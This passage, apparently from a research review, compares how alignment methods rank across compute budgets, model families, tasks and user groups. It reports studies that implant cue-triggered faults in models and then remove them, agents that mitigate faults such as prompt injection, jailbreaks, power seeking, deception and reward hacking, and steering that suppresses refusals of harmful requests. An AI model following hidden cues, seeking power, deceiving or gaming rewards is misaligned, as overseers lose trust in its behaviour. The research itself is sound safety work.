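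Suppose two methods both start at 20% and have $B=1$. Method P has a ceiling of 50% and makes half its gain in 1,000 GPU-hours, while method Q has a ceiling of 60% and needs 4,000 GPU-hours to make half its gain. P leads by 35% to 28% after 1,000 GPU-hours, the two are level at 8,000, and Q leads by 52% to 48% after 16,000. P is therefore the better choice for a team with less than 8,000 GPU-hours, but recommending it to a team with more would be wrong.

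Khatri and colleagues report that some methods that look better on a small compute budget fall behind on a large one. The performance ceiling depended on the loss function, and GSPO and CISPO had much higher ceilings than DAPO, another relative of GRPO. Many other popular changes, such as reordering the training problems or penalizing long answers, mainly affected how fast the model approached its ceiling. When two methods differ only in speed, the slower one catches up if training goes on long enough.

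The software that generates the answers and the software that trains the model calculate slightly different probabilities. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. This change has nothing to do with the method, but it mattered as much as the choice of loss.

Part of the evidence is extrapolated from curves that the team fitted to the early part of each run and then checked by training for longer. The predictions were close for stable recipes, including the team's own, ScaleRL, which came first in their comparison. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that extrapolation worked well up to about twice the computing power in mathematics, but less well in coding and planning. It also reports that the ceiling usually becomes clear only late in training, at far more computing power than most developers have. Developers who will never get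 near the ceiling should compare methods at the scale they can train at.

CISPO was the best loss in this study and the worst method in oxRL, where it scored 0.2% and 5.2%, but the two studies used different procedures. Khatri and colleagues capped the weight each token gets in the update. Li describes CISPO as a method that works on whole sentences, and kept the weights between 0.8 and 1.2. Those limits applied in 73% to 85% of cases, and one training metric came out as an invalid number. CISPO's low scores in oxRL are more likely to come from the implementation or the settings than from the model's size.

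### Results specific to one model family

All of Li's models belong to the Qwen family, and a method that works on Qwen may not work on other models. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and the model earns a reward if it is correct. They also tried rewards that were random or wrong. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a set of 500 MATH problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. On Llama and OLMo2, two other model families, random rewards helped little or made the models worse.

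This is an interaction rather than a reversal, because correct rewards still did better. But about three quarters of the gain on this Qwen model required no information about which answers were right. Someone who tested a new reward only on that model could easily have credited the reward with an improvement that almost any training would have produced.

Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the model has already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the 500 problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) adds that Qwen's developers acknowledge possible contamination in their technical report, because the training and validation problems of MATH are so similar. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesizes that spurious rewards make the model retrieve stored answers instead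 of reasoning. The gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test, which is consistent with contamination.

Another explanation is that clipping, which limits the size of each update, strengthens the model's existing tendencies. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in a style that resembles computer code, which works well. A third group of researchers calculated that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains. They also found gains on models outside the Qwen family, which they attribute to the strength of the starting model.

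*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) also found that the effect isn't unique to Qwen. Versions of OLMo-2 received random rewards for their responses to strings of random tokens. The outcome depended sharply on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, as it did for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Two versions of a model changed by different amounts when they learned from identical responses and rewards, so the result depends on which version is trained, even within a model family.

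The contamination evidence concerns a different Qwen model and a different test, so none of this proves that Li's ranking is an artefact. It does mean that a ranking from one model family needs to be repeated in another. A run with random rewards is also a useful control. If a method can't clearly beat that run, its score is weak evidence of its quality.

### Training every model on the task before testing it

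There is also evidence that rankings agree more than they seem to. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) observe in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* that models have had different amounts of preparation for a given test. A model that has seen many multiple-choice questions may beat a more capable one that hasn't. They therefore give every model the same training for a test before evaluating it.

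They applied this to 61 models from six families and 24 benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. They trained each model on each benchmark's training set for five passes, trying three learning rates, then tested the version that did best on separate validation questions. This left 1,464 trained models. For comparison, they also tested each model without this training.

With the extra training, the average Kendall's tau between two benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. If there are no exact ties, this means that two benchmarks disagreed on the order of 24% of the pairs of models on average without the extra training, and 12% with it. The largest changes were in benchmarks that had seemed to be outliers. For NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, the average tau with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. After the extra training,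 a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores.

This is a strong result about models, but it applies only partly to alignment methods. The 61 models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and any reasonable test will rank the largest above the smallest, which makes high agreement easier to reach. Methods applied to the same base model differ much less in performance, so noise will determine the order of more pairs. The team also excluded six benchmarks because of anomalies in training, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve, and this may have raised the agreement slightly.

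In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) came closer to comparing methods because they included several versions of one base model that different teams had trained in different ways. They replaced the supervised training with two stages of reinforcement learning. In the first, the model is trained on a single problem with a known answer to learn the format. In the second, it is trained on the benchmark's questions without the correct answers and is rewarded when its answer matches the majority of its own attempts.

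Before this procedure, the trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 27 points more than the base model on average. Afterwards the gap almost vanished, and the base model beat several of the trained versions. Models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept their lead. But most of the "before" scores came from the papers that introduced the trained models, so differences in testing may account for part of the 27 points. Qwen2.5-Math is also the family that improves with random rewards, but Wang and Heckel saw gaps shrink with Llama models too.

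They chose reinforcement learning because the results of the supervised version depend on its training data. When they trained a smaller Qwen2.5-Math model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, its accuracy on the 500 MATH problems varied by more than 16 points. With their own procedure, changing the single practice problem changed the result by less than 1 point. Even when every model gets the same preparation, then, someone still has to choose what that preparation is.

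Whether extra training makes a comparison of methods fairer depends on what the developer will do with the model. If they plan to adapt it to a task, the scores after that training matter, and an early lead that disappears shouldn't affect the choice. If users will get the model as it is, the scores without extra training matter, as Zhang and colleagues accept. Extra training could also remove the differences that a safety comparison is meant to measure, because training every model to refuse the requests in a safety test might make all of them refuse, including those whose original alignment method had failed.

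Li prepared every method equally for GSM8K by training on its data before the test. DPO and SFT still changed places between two model sizes, so equal preparation doesn't guarantee a stable order. The models had no such preparation for MATH or the general tests. Testing whether methods keep their order across tasks would require training a model with each method on each task's own data, with several seeds, and comparing the orders. Neither Li nor Zhang and colleagues did this.

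## Comparing methods for removing a specific misbehaviour

Sometimes a developer wants to remove one fault from a model, such as agreeing with whatever a user claims. This involves fewer scores to weigh against each other than improving the model in general, so the same method might work best more often. SFT worked best every time in one set of experiments, but those experiments suited it, and results on faults that arise naturally are much less uniform.

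### Removing an implanted fault

In a 2026 technical report that is still in progress and has not been peer reviewed, researchers tested ways to remove faults they had implanted in models. They used SFT to train three models to answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, incorrectly whenever the prompt contained a certain cue. For the grader fault, the cue was Python code that appeared to reveal the answer a grading program expects. For the metadata fault, it was a formatted label containing the answer, and for the sycophancy fault, it was the opinion of an invented authority. The trained models followed the cue at least 98.5% of the time.

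The team then tried to remove each fault with SFT, GRPO, PPO, DPO and SDFT, a form of self-distillation in which a copy of the model acts as the teacher. These are the percentage points by which each method lowered the rate of following the cue:

| Fault | Model | SFT | GRPO | PPO | SDFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader | Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.2 | 0.0 |
| Grader | Llama-3.2-3B | 93.3 | 53.1 | 49.7 | 70.4 | 2.5 |
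| Grader | GPT-OSS-20B | 89.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | not reported | 1.0 |
| Metadata | Qwen3-4B | 73.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| Metadata | Llama-3.2-3B | 87.8 | 57.2 | 75.4 | 22.5 | 0.6 |
| Metadata | GPT-OSS-20B | 87.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | not reported | 68.0 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen3-4B | 70.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.2-3B | 94.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.4 | 0.0 |
| Sycophancy | GPT-OSS-20B | 90.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | not reported | 2.0 |

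SFT comes first in all nine rows, but the other methods have no consistent order. On the metadata fault, DPO trails PPO by 75 points with Llama and leads it by 67.5 with GPT-OSS-20B. The reinforcement learning results vary so much between seeds that this apparent rank reversal could be luck. Across three seeds, GRPO lowered Llama's grader fault by 82, 77 and 0 points, and PPO lowered its metadata fault by 98, 32 and 96. Two of those three PPO runs did better than SFT's average of 88, so SFT leads that row because it was more reliable.

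### Why GRPO and PPO can receive no signal

GRPO gives each answer in a group an advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's score, $\bar r$ the group's average and $s$ its standard deviation. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If every answer in the group follows the cue, every $r_i-\bar r$ is zero and the model doesn't change. It then gives the same answers to the next prompt, and training never gets started.

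PPO usually subtracts a predicted score, rather than a group average, from each answer's score. But when every answer gets the same score, an accurate prediction equals that score, and the difference is again zero.

The training logs support this explanation, as they show no answer with a nonzero advantage in the failed runs. The team also sampled eight answers to each of 30 prompts. At temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, the Qwen and Llama models followed the cue every time. At 2.0, Qwen still always followed it, and two versions of Llama gave a different answer on only two or three prompts.

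Rare lucky samples could explain the differences between seeds. If one answer in a group of eight is correct, its advantage is $\sqrt 7$, or about 2.6, and the update makes that answer more likely. Later groups then contain more correct answers, which speeds up learning. A run that never samples a correct answer stays at zero. However, the sampling test did not predict which runs would succeed, since the version of Llama that GRPO failed to repair gave slightly more varied answers than one it repaired.

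A higher temperature should make lucky samples more common. With eight answers per prompt at a temperature of 1.5, GRPO removed the metadata fault completely and PPO almost did. With sixteen answers there was no improvement, and no high-temperature setting worked on the grader fault. The team suggests that the extra samples dilute the signal. But sixteen answers also give the model twice as many chances to find a correct one, so luck seems at least as likely an explanation.

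### How DPO's loss can fall while behaviour stays the same

DPO does receive a signal, but its loss can fall almost to zero without changing what the model does. Suppose the faulty model gives the cued answer with probability 99.9% and the correct one with probability 0.001%. Training then raises the probability of the correct answer a hundredfold, to 0.1%, and barely changes that of the cued one. The log-probability of the correct answer rises by 4.6. With $\beta=1$, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.01, and the weight on this pair's gradient falls to 2% of its initial value. The model still gives the cued answer more than 99% of the time.

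SFT avoids this problem because its loss depends on how probable the correct answer is, not on how much more probable it has become. When the correct answer has a probability of 0.1%, the SFT loss is $-\log 0.001$, or 6.9. The loss approaches zero only when the model gives the correct answer almost every time.

Margin saturation, the team's name for DPO's problem, can't fully explain it. With $\beta=0.01$, the same hundredfold increase only lowers the loss to 0.67, and the gradient is almost as strong as before, so DPO should keep improving. But when the team tried values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 1, with two, five or ten passes through the data, on three combinations of model and fault, the fault became no rarer in 35 of the 36 configurations. In the other, its rate fell by 0.6 points.

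The learning rate may have been too low, since this search did not vary it. The team also points out that DPO is an offline method, so it never trains on the faulty answers the model itself produces.

In the DPO runs on GPT-OSS-20B, the loss fell from 1.59 to −7.70, but the standard DPO loss starts at 0.69 and can't be negative. Either the implementation or the logged quantity must have been non-standard. DPO's only success, the 68-point reduction of the metadata fault, was on this model.

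### How far to trust SFT's lead

The experiment's design favoured SFT. The team implanted each fault by SFT on MMLU questions that contained the cue and a wrong answer. For the repair, they used MMLU questions with the same cue and the correct answer, so SFT only had to reverse the earlier training. Developers who find a fault in a real model rarely know what caused it or everything that triggers it. The team acknowledges this and wants to repeat the comparison with general safety data. They also note that GRPO and PPO included a penalty for moving away from the faulty model, which would slow any repair.

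SFT may also have taught the models to avoid any answer the cue suggested, even a correct one. Llama followed the cue 25% of the time before the team implanted the grader fault, but only 6.7% of the time after the repair. This could have happened if the cue always pointed to a wrong answer in the repair data.

GPT-OSS-20B already followed the grader cue in 91.5% of cases, the metadata cue in 88.5% and the sycophancy cue in 98.0% before any faults were implanted. Implanting them added 2 to 10.5 percentage points. A third of the table therefore mostly measures how well each method suppresses an existing tendency. That is arguably a more realistic test, and SFT did well on it, but it provides little evidence of how well the methods remove an implanted objective.

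SFT's lead was also smaller when the team tested the repaired Qwen and Llama models on held-out questions before a further stage of training. The models followed the cue in 47% of cases after SFT, 67% after PPO, 70% after GRPO, 82% after SDFT and 89% after DPO. The table implies a rate of about 20% for SFT on these models. SFT still ranks first, but it leads PPO by 20 points instead of about 60, and the team doesn't explain the difference.

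The next stage gives some evidence that SFT's advantage extends beyond the original repair data. After the failed DPO repair, the team ran ordinary SFT on new questions from MMLU and from ARC, a science test. This cut the rate of following the cue from 89% to 36%, while DPO on the same kind of data raised it to 96%. The questions were all multiple-choice, with a known correct answer to imitate. SFT has often done worse on broader goals. It finished last on safety in Janiak and colleagues' comparison and last on mathematics among Li's methods at 7 billion parameters.

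### Ten faults that arise without implantation

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied faults that models already had. They had AI agents search for the best method rather than comparing a fixed list. The paper was originally titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The revised version drops "reliably" from the title and adds "largely" to the claim that the chosen methods preserve general capability.

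The agents, built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten faults:

| Fault | What the model does wrong | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | Phi-4-mini |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | Llama-3.2-3B |
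| Deception | States something it knows to be false | Gemma-2-2B |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Social bias | Writes differently about people from different groups | Olmo-3-7B |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | Phi-4-mini |
| Reward hacking | Pursues a proxy instead of what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B |

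Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a method, train the model for about half an hour on one GPU, and receive a score based on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the team measured what share of the gap between the untreated model's score and a perfect score the method closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero. The agents could not use benchmark data or answers from a stronger model.

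The agents proposed 1,601 methods, of which 56% were mainly SFT, 28% mainly preference methods such as DPO, and 14% self-distillation. One kind of method dominated the proposals for each of the ten faults, but the dominant kind varied by fault. Self-distillation made up 98% of the proposals for sycophancy, and preference methods made up 95% of those for power seeking. For jailbreaks and concealed uncertainty, the agents started with SFT and switched to preference methods about halfway through, when these began to score better.

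This doesn't prove that each fault needs its own method. The agents started from the existing literature on each fault and could see one another's results, so they may have settled on a familiar method too early. In another experiment, the team accepted only proposals that an LLM judge considered surprising, then tested the winners with Petri, a tool in which one language model tries to provoke bad behaviour from another in conversation. The surprising method was much safer than the usual one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. The study also spread the ten faults over five models, choosing models with plenty of room to improve on each fault, so some differences between faults may be differences between models.

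### SFT and self-distillation on sycophancy

For sycophancy, the team compared kinds of training more directly by restricting what the agents could try:

| Methods allowed | Share of the gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| SFT on any data the agents could build | 4.5% |
| SFT on unmodified public data | 6.0% |
| SFT plus self-distillation, any data | 18.7% |
| No restriction | 26.4% |

Self-distillation trains a model to match the word probabilities of a frozen copy of itself. If the copy receives the question without the user's opinion, for instance, the model learns to ignore that opinion. The method that won without restrictions also altered the copy's internal activations to make it less sycophantic.

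SFT alone did far worse in this study than SFT with self-distillation. In the experiments with implanted faults, SFT reduced sycophancy by 71 to 94 points, while self-distillation reduced it by at most 11. The two studies measured different behaviour on different models, so they don't establish a rank reversal. The implanted-fault experiments tested deference to an invented expert on multiple-choice questions, and the training data contained the correct answers. The other study used broader tests, including feedback on users' work, and its agents had no stronger model to supply good answers. SFT may need good answers in its training data to do well.

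The team ran only one search for each restriction, and the results are noisy. SFT on any data scored below SFT on public data, even though the agents could have used public data in both searches. When the team repeated searches in a related experiment on sycophancy, the results varied by more than the differences between conditions, which were as large as 12 points. The 8-point gap between the last two rows could therefore be due to chance, while the 20-point gap between SFT and the unrestricted search is more convincing. The geometric mean also makes SFT look weaker than it was on some tests. On the feedback benchmark, for example, SFT closed 37% to 41% of the gap, compared with 68% for the unrestricted winner.

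### One fault, several tests

Methods for removing even a narrow fault can rank differently on different tests. When the agents optimised for a single prompt-injection benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so it made the model worse on the second. For jailbreaks, three teams of agents each optimised for a different benchmark, and each team's best method had almost no average effect on the benchmarks that team had not optimised for.

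Using several benchmarks helped the results generalise. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untreated model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the original size. But these tests compared each method only with the untreated model, so they don't show whether the best method on a small model would still beat the other methods on a large one.

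The order near the top of the agents' leaderboards was also a poor guide to which method worked best in conversation. Chen and colleagues used Petri, where lower scores are safer, to test four methods from different parts of the deception leaderboard. The top-ranked method scored 5.7 and one from the middle scored 5.4, which is a tie. The leaderboard could separate bad methods from decent ones, as the worst of the four scored 8.1, compared with 7.5 for the untreated model. For prompt injection, the top-ranked method scored 2.1 and one from the middle scored 2.5.

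### Side effects of removing a fault

The reported methods all lowered scores on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. For five of the ten faults, the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. The method for reward hacking also lowered the score on GSM8K by 10 points. The methods still passed the team's check on general ability because each drop was within the margin of error. That check can only detect losses of more than about 11 to 13 points. But chance alone would be unlikely to lower IFEval scores for all ten faults.

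Some methods also make a model refuse too many harmless requests, and this side effect changed which method ranked first in a week-long search on GLM-4-32B. Agents tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. The safest method scored 48.0 but caused too many of these refusals, and the eventual winner scored 21.6. Of the 73 methods the team rejected, 69 had the same problem.

### The comparison with human researchers

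Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers for methods to reduce seven of the faults. Each had at least a year of experience in technical AI safety and had published on one of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the gap for deception and people closed 20%, although the paper's appendix gives 82% for the agents' best method.

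The researchers and the agents worked under very unequal conditions. The researchers could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents kept the best of about 150 scored methods for each fault, a selection that also inflates their score. Giving an idea zero for failing to improve a single benchmark is especially harsh when nobody can adjust it. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and scored above zero. The team accepts that this is not a direct comparison and that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better.

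For deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method used the same basic approach. Both trained the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure, using its own honest answers as targets. The large gap in their results therefore reflects details and tuning more than the choice of approach. The team also ran agents 30 times with the human ideas as starting points and 30 times without them. Both groups did about equally well, which also suggests that the ability to test and revise mattered more than the initial idea.

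### Steering a model's activations

Developers can also try to remove a fault without training the model. Steering changes the activations, which are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a prompt. A common approach starts with the average activations on examples with and without the behaviour, $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$, and takes the difference as a direction, $d=\mu^+-\mu^-$. The developer can then add a multiple of this direction to an activation $v$, or remove the part of $v$ that lies along it:

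$$v'=v+\alpha d\qquad\text{or}\qquad v'=v-\frac{v\cdot d}{d\cdot d}\,d$$

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, compared five methods on three models. DIM removes the direction, and ACE replaces it with its average level in examples without the behaviour. CAA, PCA and LAT add a direction, but find it in different ways. The team used each method to reduce hallucination and social bias, and also to suppress refusals of harmful requests. They then divided the share of the gap closed on the target behaviour by the typical size of the changes in all other behaviours. A higher ratio is better, and a negative one means that steering made the target behaviour worse:

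| Behaviour | Model | ACE | CAA | DIM | LAT | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Gemma | 5.96 | 0.00 | none | −0.73 | −0.25 |
| Refusal | Llama | 7.91 | 0.90 | 6.70 | −0.29 | 0.54 |
| Refusal | Qwen | 9.68 | 0.17 | 4.62 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Hallucination | Gemma | −0.96 | 0.04 | −0.66 | −0.31 | −0.79 |
| Hallucination | Llama | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.76 |
| Hallucination | Qwen | 1.20 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
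| Bias | Gemma | 2.00 | −0.41 | 5.22 | 7.05 | 1.77 |
| Bias | Llama | 4.19 | 4.26 | 5.61 | 1.42 | 2.13 |
| Bias | Qwen | 2.15 | −0.05 | 6.88 | 8.37 | 5.31 |

Each of the five methods has the highest ratio in at least one row. ACE ranks first on refusal for all three models, but suppressing refusals removes a safeguard rather than a misbehaviour. On hallucination, each model has a different top method, and Gemma's has almost no effect. On bias, LAT ranks first on Gemma and Qwen but last on Llama.

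Kendall's tau between the five methods' rankings on Llama and Qwen is 0.4 for refusal, −0.2 for hallucination and −0.4 for bias. With so few methods, chance could easily produce any of these values, and the ratios have no error bars. Still, there is no sign of a ranking that holds across models.

A weak method can also have a high ratio. Steering never closed as much as 20% of the gap on bias, so LAT's high ratios there come from small improvements with even smaller side effects. The search for settings was also slightly unequal, because the team tried several strengths for CAA, PCA and LAT, while DIM and ACE have no strength to adjust. DIM has no refusal result on Gemma because every direction disturbed the model's ordinary answers more than the team's limit allowed.

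Some side effects also varied by model. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. A developer who tested only one model would have expected the wrong shift in the other.

Siu and colleagues chose new settings for each combination of method, model and behaviour. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) instead tests each steering method with the same settings in every scenario. This is closer to what a developer faces when one configuration has to handle every request.

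The best method varied less between sizes of the same model family than between families. LAT had the best ratio on bias for Qwen models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and ACE had the best on refusal and hallucination at 3 and 7 billion. Steering results on a small model may therefore be a useful guide to a larger one from the same family, but a developer who switches to another family should run the comparison again.

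## Checking whether a ranking holds for different users

The people who use a model are also part of its deployment context, and they can change while the base model, the data and the task stay the same. Most comparisons report one win rate, averaged over everyone who rated the answers. This average can hide groups who prefer different methods, as in this invented example of the share of users each method satisfies:

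| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 80% | 40% |
| Method B | 62% | 62% |

If group 1 is a share $g$ of all users, method A satisfies $80g+40(1-g)$ per cent of them, which exceeds the other method's 62% only when $g$ is above 0.55. A wins 68% to 62% when 70% of users are in group 1, but loses 56% to 62% when 40% are. A company that tests on one population and sells to another could therefore choose the wrong method even if it ran the test perfectly.

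A developer may also care most about the group that fares worse, in which case B is always better because A satisfies only 40% of group 2. A developer who can tell the groups apart can use both methods, giving A to group 1 and B to group 2. When the groups are the same size, this satisfies 71% of users, compared with 60% for A alone and 62% for B alone.

Finding such a pattern takes many raters. By the same kind of calculation as for seeds, detecting A's 18-point lead in group 1 takes about 100 people per method, and detecting a 5-point lead takes about 1,300. Each group needs this many people, so a study large enough to rank two methods overall may be far too small to rank them within every country or age group.

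### Disagreement about answers

Researchers have measured in some detail how much people disagree about models' answers. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants chose their own topics and used a sliding scale to rate the answers that up to four models gave to their first prompt.

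The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among people in the US than it did overall, a 7-billion-parameter Llama ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. The ranking also depended on the topic. Zephyr-7B did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in ordinary ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite. Some of these differences are probably noise. When Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 people, the collective preference was spread fairly evenly over the top ten models, so a small regional group could easily reorder them by chance.

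The team also simulated letting a sample of people choose one model for everybody. When 100 white Americans chose, the US population as a whole did slightly better than when a representative 100 chose, but non-white Americans did worse. The all-white panel would therefore have ranked higher on a population-wide average.

No model won a majority. The most popular one in the US had a 45% chance of getting the top rating when it appeared beside three others, well above the 25% expected by chance. Kirk and colleagues reasonably conclude that no single model will satisfy everyone, but a model with this result could still beat every rival in one-to-one comparisons.

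A year later, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) reported a larger survey in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, covering 3,000 people in each of five countries (the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India). Each person saw 20 everyday prompts in their own language and chose one of four answers to each. One was Llama 3.3's ordinary answer. The other three leaned towards one end of a scale of values, the other end, or neither. One scale ran from traditional to secular values, and another from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress autonomy and diversity.

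People's choices varied widely on both scales in all five countries, and the countries' results were similar. The answers of 21 language models varied far less. In English, nearly all of them leaned towards secular and self-expression values, which matched only 41% of people's scores.

However, the spread among people is probably smaller than it looks. The main analysis excludes every prompt on which a participant chose the ordinary Llama answer, and US participants chose it 61% of the time. About 14 of each person's 20 prompts concerned these two scales, so a US participant's score on each scale is based on roughly three choices. With so few choices, people with identical tastes would get quite different scores. The exclusion also hides a difference between countries, because Indian participants chose the ordinary answer only 35% of the time.

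The same team then released Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. At least ten people compared the same answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study how they disagree about them. In PRISM, each prompt has only one rater.

### Disagreement about methods

Users who disagree about which answers are better can still agree about which alignment method is better. Suppose one user likes short answers and another likes long ones, but both dislike invented facts. If method A leads to fewer invented facts than method B and the answers are equally long, both users will prefer A. The ranking reverses only if the methods' answers differ in a way that the two users value differently. Length could plausibly be such a difference, since DPO's answers were much less concise than PPO's in Janiak and colleagues' tests.

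Few studies compare methods by user group. Zhang, Milli and colleagues come close with an experiment that used prompts from PRISM and simulated four kinds of user. A language model, GPT-4o, played each user by always preferring the answer that showed more of one value. The team tried to teach each preference to two Llama models by putting ten examples in the prompt, by SFT, and by DPO or GRPO after SFT. These are the win rates against the original model:

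| Preferred value | Model | Prompting | SFT | DPO | GRPO | GRPO's drift penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | 8B | 53.8 | 57.0 | 70.1 | 64.4 | 0.1 |
| Traditional | 8B | 52.5 | 69.6 | 81.2 | 82.7 | 0.1 |
| Self-expression | 8B | 77.0 | 77.1 | 95.8 | 87.7 | 0.1 |
| Survival | 8B | 42.8 | 73.9 | 80.8 | 79.6 | 0.1 |
| Secular | 70B | 56.2 | 55.3 | 64.0 | 54.6 | 0.4 |
| Traditional | 70B | 58.5 | 70.8 | 81.6 | 79.4 | 0.05 |
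| Self-expression | 70B | 86.2 | 70.3 | 87.1 | 63.7 | 0.4 |
| Survival | 70B | 53.0 | 78.4 | 85.2 | 88.4 | 0.05 |

On the 70-billion-parameter model, prompting beat GRPO by 22.5 points for self-expression but lost to it by 35.4 for survival. The choice of test prompts can't explain gaps this large, but the drift penalty might. The team set the penalty separately for each case to stop GRPO from ruining the model, and made it eight times as strong for self-expression as for survival. On the 8-billion-parameter model, where the penalty was the same for all four values, GRPO beat prompting every time. The reversal is genuine if GRPO needs a heavier penalty for some preferences, but the tuning caused it if a light penalty would have worked for all of them.

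The reversal between prompting and SFT is harder to dismiss, because neither method's settings changed from one value to the other. On the larger model, prompting beats SFT by 15.9 points for self-expression but trails it by 25.4 for survival. This is probably because the original model already leans towards self-expression, so a few examples can strengthen that tendency, while the opposite preference takes training. On the smaller model, the two methods tie for self-expression, so the reversal may depend on model size.

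The top of the ranking is much steadier. DPO is first or tied for first in seven of the eight rows. In the eighth it trails GRPO by 3.2 points, which would not be statistically significant after correcting for eight comparisons. A developer choosing among these four methods would pick DPO for any of the simulated users. But real people don't judge every answer by one value, and GPT-4o's choices matched the team's labels only 86% of the time on the first scale and 78% on the second. GPT-4o also supplied GRPO's rewards and scored the final models, which could favour GRPO.

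The training data mattered more than the choice between DPO and GRPO. For all these results, Llama was told to represent diverse values and wrote the candidate answers together in sets of four. When the team sampled the answers independently, as developers usually do, DPO's win rate for traditional values on the larger model fell from 81.6% to 49.8%. Independent sampling rarely produces a traditional answer, so no method can learn that some people would prefer one.

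In *Beyond a Global Norm*, Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026) compared seven ways of adapting an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, without training it, to real PRISM users' individual sensitivity to toxic language. They measured how much closer each method moved the toxicity scores of the model's answer to those of the answer the person had rated highest. Adding a safety instruction and examples to the prompt worked best, reducing the distance by 47%, compared with 28% to 35% for the other methods. But this method ranked among the worst at fitting the changes to each person's own profile, so part of its lead came from making the language milder for everyone.

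The strongest method differed between some racial and age groups, and in one case adaptation made the match worse. With 200 test prompts divided among the groups, the methods could be tied in several of these comparisons. Diaconescu and colleagues also inferred each person's sensitivity from automatic scores of the answers they had disliked, so people who happened to see more toxic answers could appear more sensitive.

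Other studies suggest that rankings hold across users. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) compares methods for fitting a model to a demographic group, over 52 combinations of base model and group. DPO fitted the group better than a one-line description of it in the prompt in nearly every combination, but DPO had the advantage of learning from tens of thousands of preferences. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) reports that how well a reward model matches people's opinions depends more on the model than on the demographic group. That suggests some reward models match opinions much better than others across all groups, though models that score about the same could still rank differently from one group to another.

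### One reward model for conflicting preferences

When people disagree, a method has to turn their conflicting choices into one model. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out how the usual reward model combines these choices. It is given the prompt and the answers but not who made the choice, so it assigns each answer a single reward for everyone.

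Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of people who prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$, and $r_a$ the reward the model learns for $a$. The Bradley–Terry loss is at its minimum when, for every answer $a$,

$$\sum_{b\neq a}\sigma(r_a-r_b)=\sum_{b\neq a}p(a,b)$$

The right side adds up how often $a$ beats each other answer in the data, and the left side is the sum that the learned rewards predict. A higher $r_a$ raises the left side, so answers with a higher average share of wins get higher rewards. This is the same order the Borda count gives, a voting rule in which a candidate gets one point for every rival a voter ranks below it.

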